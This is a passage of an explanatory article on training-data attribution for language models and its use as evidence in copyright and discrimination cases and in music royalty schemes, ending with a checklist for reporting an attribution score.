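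If a careful developer would have replaced the disputed source, the perturbation should do the same rather than simply remove it. The replacement should be whatever was realistically available, such as a licensed collection or a filtered version of the same source. An ordinary mixture score instead spreads the source's share over all the other data in proportion. If the alternative would have caused just as much harm, the choice between the two sources did not affect how much harm occurred.

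No attribution score can show what the developer knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. Suppose a developer had reason to think that a source had a 10% chance of being fully responsible for some harm and a 90% chance of having no effect. The degree of blame is 0.1, even if the harm then occurs. Evidence for these probabilities has to come from internal tests, warnings and correspondence.

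*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) proposes a way to examine training decisions in copyright cases. The plaintiff first makes a basic case for infringement. The defendant then releases training details and an initial analysis, and the plaintiff has to identify unfair training decisions or gaps in the analysis. The court can ask for further experiments if the evidence is unclear. This procedure would suit questions about alternative sources, because usually only the developer has the data and equipment to run the comparison.

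Attribution also can't replace measuring the behaviour itself. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a case about alleged discrimination by Workday's hiring software, and argues that the plaintiffs needed records of how real applicants had scored and whether they had advanced. Workday offered data used to train one of its models, but training data can't show whether the software rejected members of protected groups more often.

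### Courts and payment schemes

It is not clear that any court or regulator relied on an attribution score in 2025 or 2026. The best-known copyright disputes depended on other evidence.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Experts on both sides tested how much of the books the models could reproduce, and neither side got more than about 50 words from any book. These tests measure a model's output without perturbing its training data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on the training claim, largely because the authors had presented no real evidence for what the judge considered their most promising argument, that Llama would flood the market with competing works.

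Attribution could be relevant to that argument. Under US fair use law, courts consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. The matching experiment would therefore be to retrain the model without any of the books used without permission, not just those by the thirteen authors, and measure how well it could write competing books. Leave-one-out scores for the individual books would be nearly irrelevant.

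Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the court ruled for the publisher Thomson Reuters, rejecting the fair use defence of an AI company that had copied protected material for its training data. The act at issue was the copying, which takes place whether or not the material later measurably influences a model.

*Who Owns the Output?* (2025) argues that attribution can provide forensic evidence in such cases. Its example is a training image whose digital watermark reappears in a model's output. The watermark is good evidence that the developer used the image, but it isn't good evidence of how much the image affected the output. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* distinguishes between similarity to an output, causal influence on the model, and use in the model's development. Evidence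 for one of these doesn't establish the others.

Music companies have gone furthest towards using attribution for payment. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) describes an agreement between SOCAN, which collects royalties for more than 200,000 Canadian and other members, and the start-up Musical AI. Creators can opt in to AI use and are due credit and payment when their work leaves a "measurable imprint" on a generated track. Musical AI's system produces reports that can be used in royalty calculations. Payment may take some time, judging by the headline of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026). In the same month, July 2026, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced a similar plan to track independent artists' work in AI-generated music and share the revenue.

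The coverage and announcements don't specify a perturbation for either scheme. The choice matters for the artists because a scheme based on leave-one-out would pay little for songs with many close substitutes, while one based on similarity might pay for a song the generator never learned from.

### How parties can influence the scores

Anyone with a stake in the result has a reason to choose the attribution method that favors them. In the three-number model with the query 5, a supplier of the 0 would argue for exact removal, which gives the 0 a score of zero, and against the influence function, which makes it the most harmful example. People have plenty of opportunity to do this with language models, since Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between different families of attribution methods.

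A party can also leave the sign convention vague, so that readers mistake a harmful example for a helpful one. It can choose a zero point that makes its own data look better, or group the data so that large positive and negative effects cancel. These choices can mislead readers even if every score is calculated correctly. Agreeing on the specification before anyone sees the results would remove most of this freedom.

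Participants can change their data to raise their attribution scores. In distributed training, several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data, and they may use attribution to divide the rewards. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found that a single participant can substantially inflate its score without making the shared model less accurate. In one example, this reduced most of the honest participants' shares. An accurate model is therefore no evidence that its attribution scores are trustworthy, and payment schemes need some way to inspect what participants contributed.

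### What to report with a score

Outsiders often can't inspect the training data. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* notes that Meta's own FAQ described the data mixes for Llama 2 as "intentionally withheld for competitive reasons". Even so, a developer can describe a score precisely enough for a court-appointed expert, or anyone else with access, to recalculate it. The report should include:

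- The claim that the score supports. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends naming the affected party, the operation at issue, the protected resource, the stage of the pipeline and the institutional context.
- The exact versions of the model and training data, what counts as one example, and how the calculation treats copies and near-copies.
- The query, the settings for generating answers, and the measured behaviour. If the behaviour is a stand-in, such as the loss, the report should give evidence that it tracks the behaviour in the claim.
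- The perturbation and its size, including whether the remaining data gain weight when an example loses it.
- The counterfactual training process, including its starting point, length, batch order, random seeds and any damping.
- What a positive score means, what a score of zero means, and the unit.
- The estimator, its agreement with exact results on at least a sample of examples, and the variation between training runs.
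- The effect of the same perturbation on randomly chosen data of the same size.
- All the methods, behaviours and groupings that the analysts tried, and whether they chose the one they report before seeing the results.
- Which data, code and checkpoints another party can obtain, and on what terms.

In the three-number model, the training set is 0, 3 and 9, and the measured behaviour is the fitted value $t$. If we remove the 9, average the loss over the two remaining numbers and refit exactly, $t$ falls from 4 to 1.5. The score of the 9 is therefore +2.5 in units of $t$. A positive score means that more weight on the 9 raises $t$, and a score of zero means that removing it has no effect.
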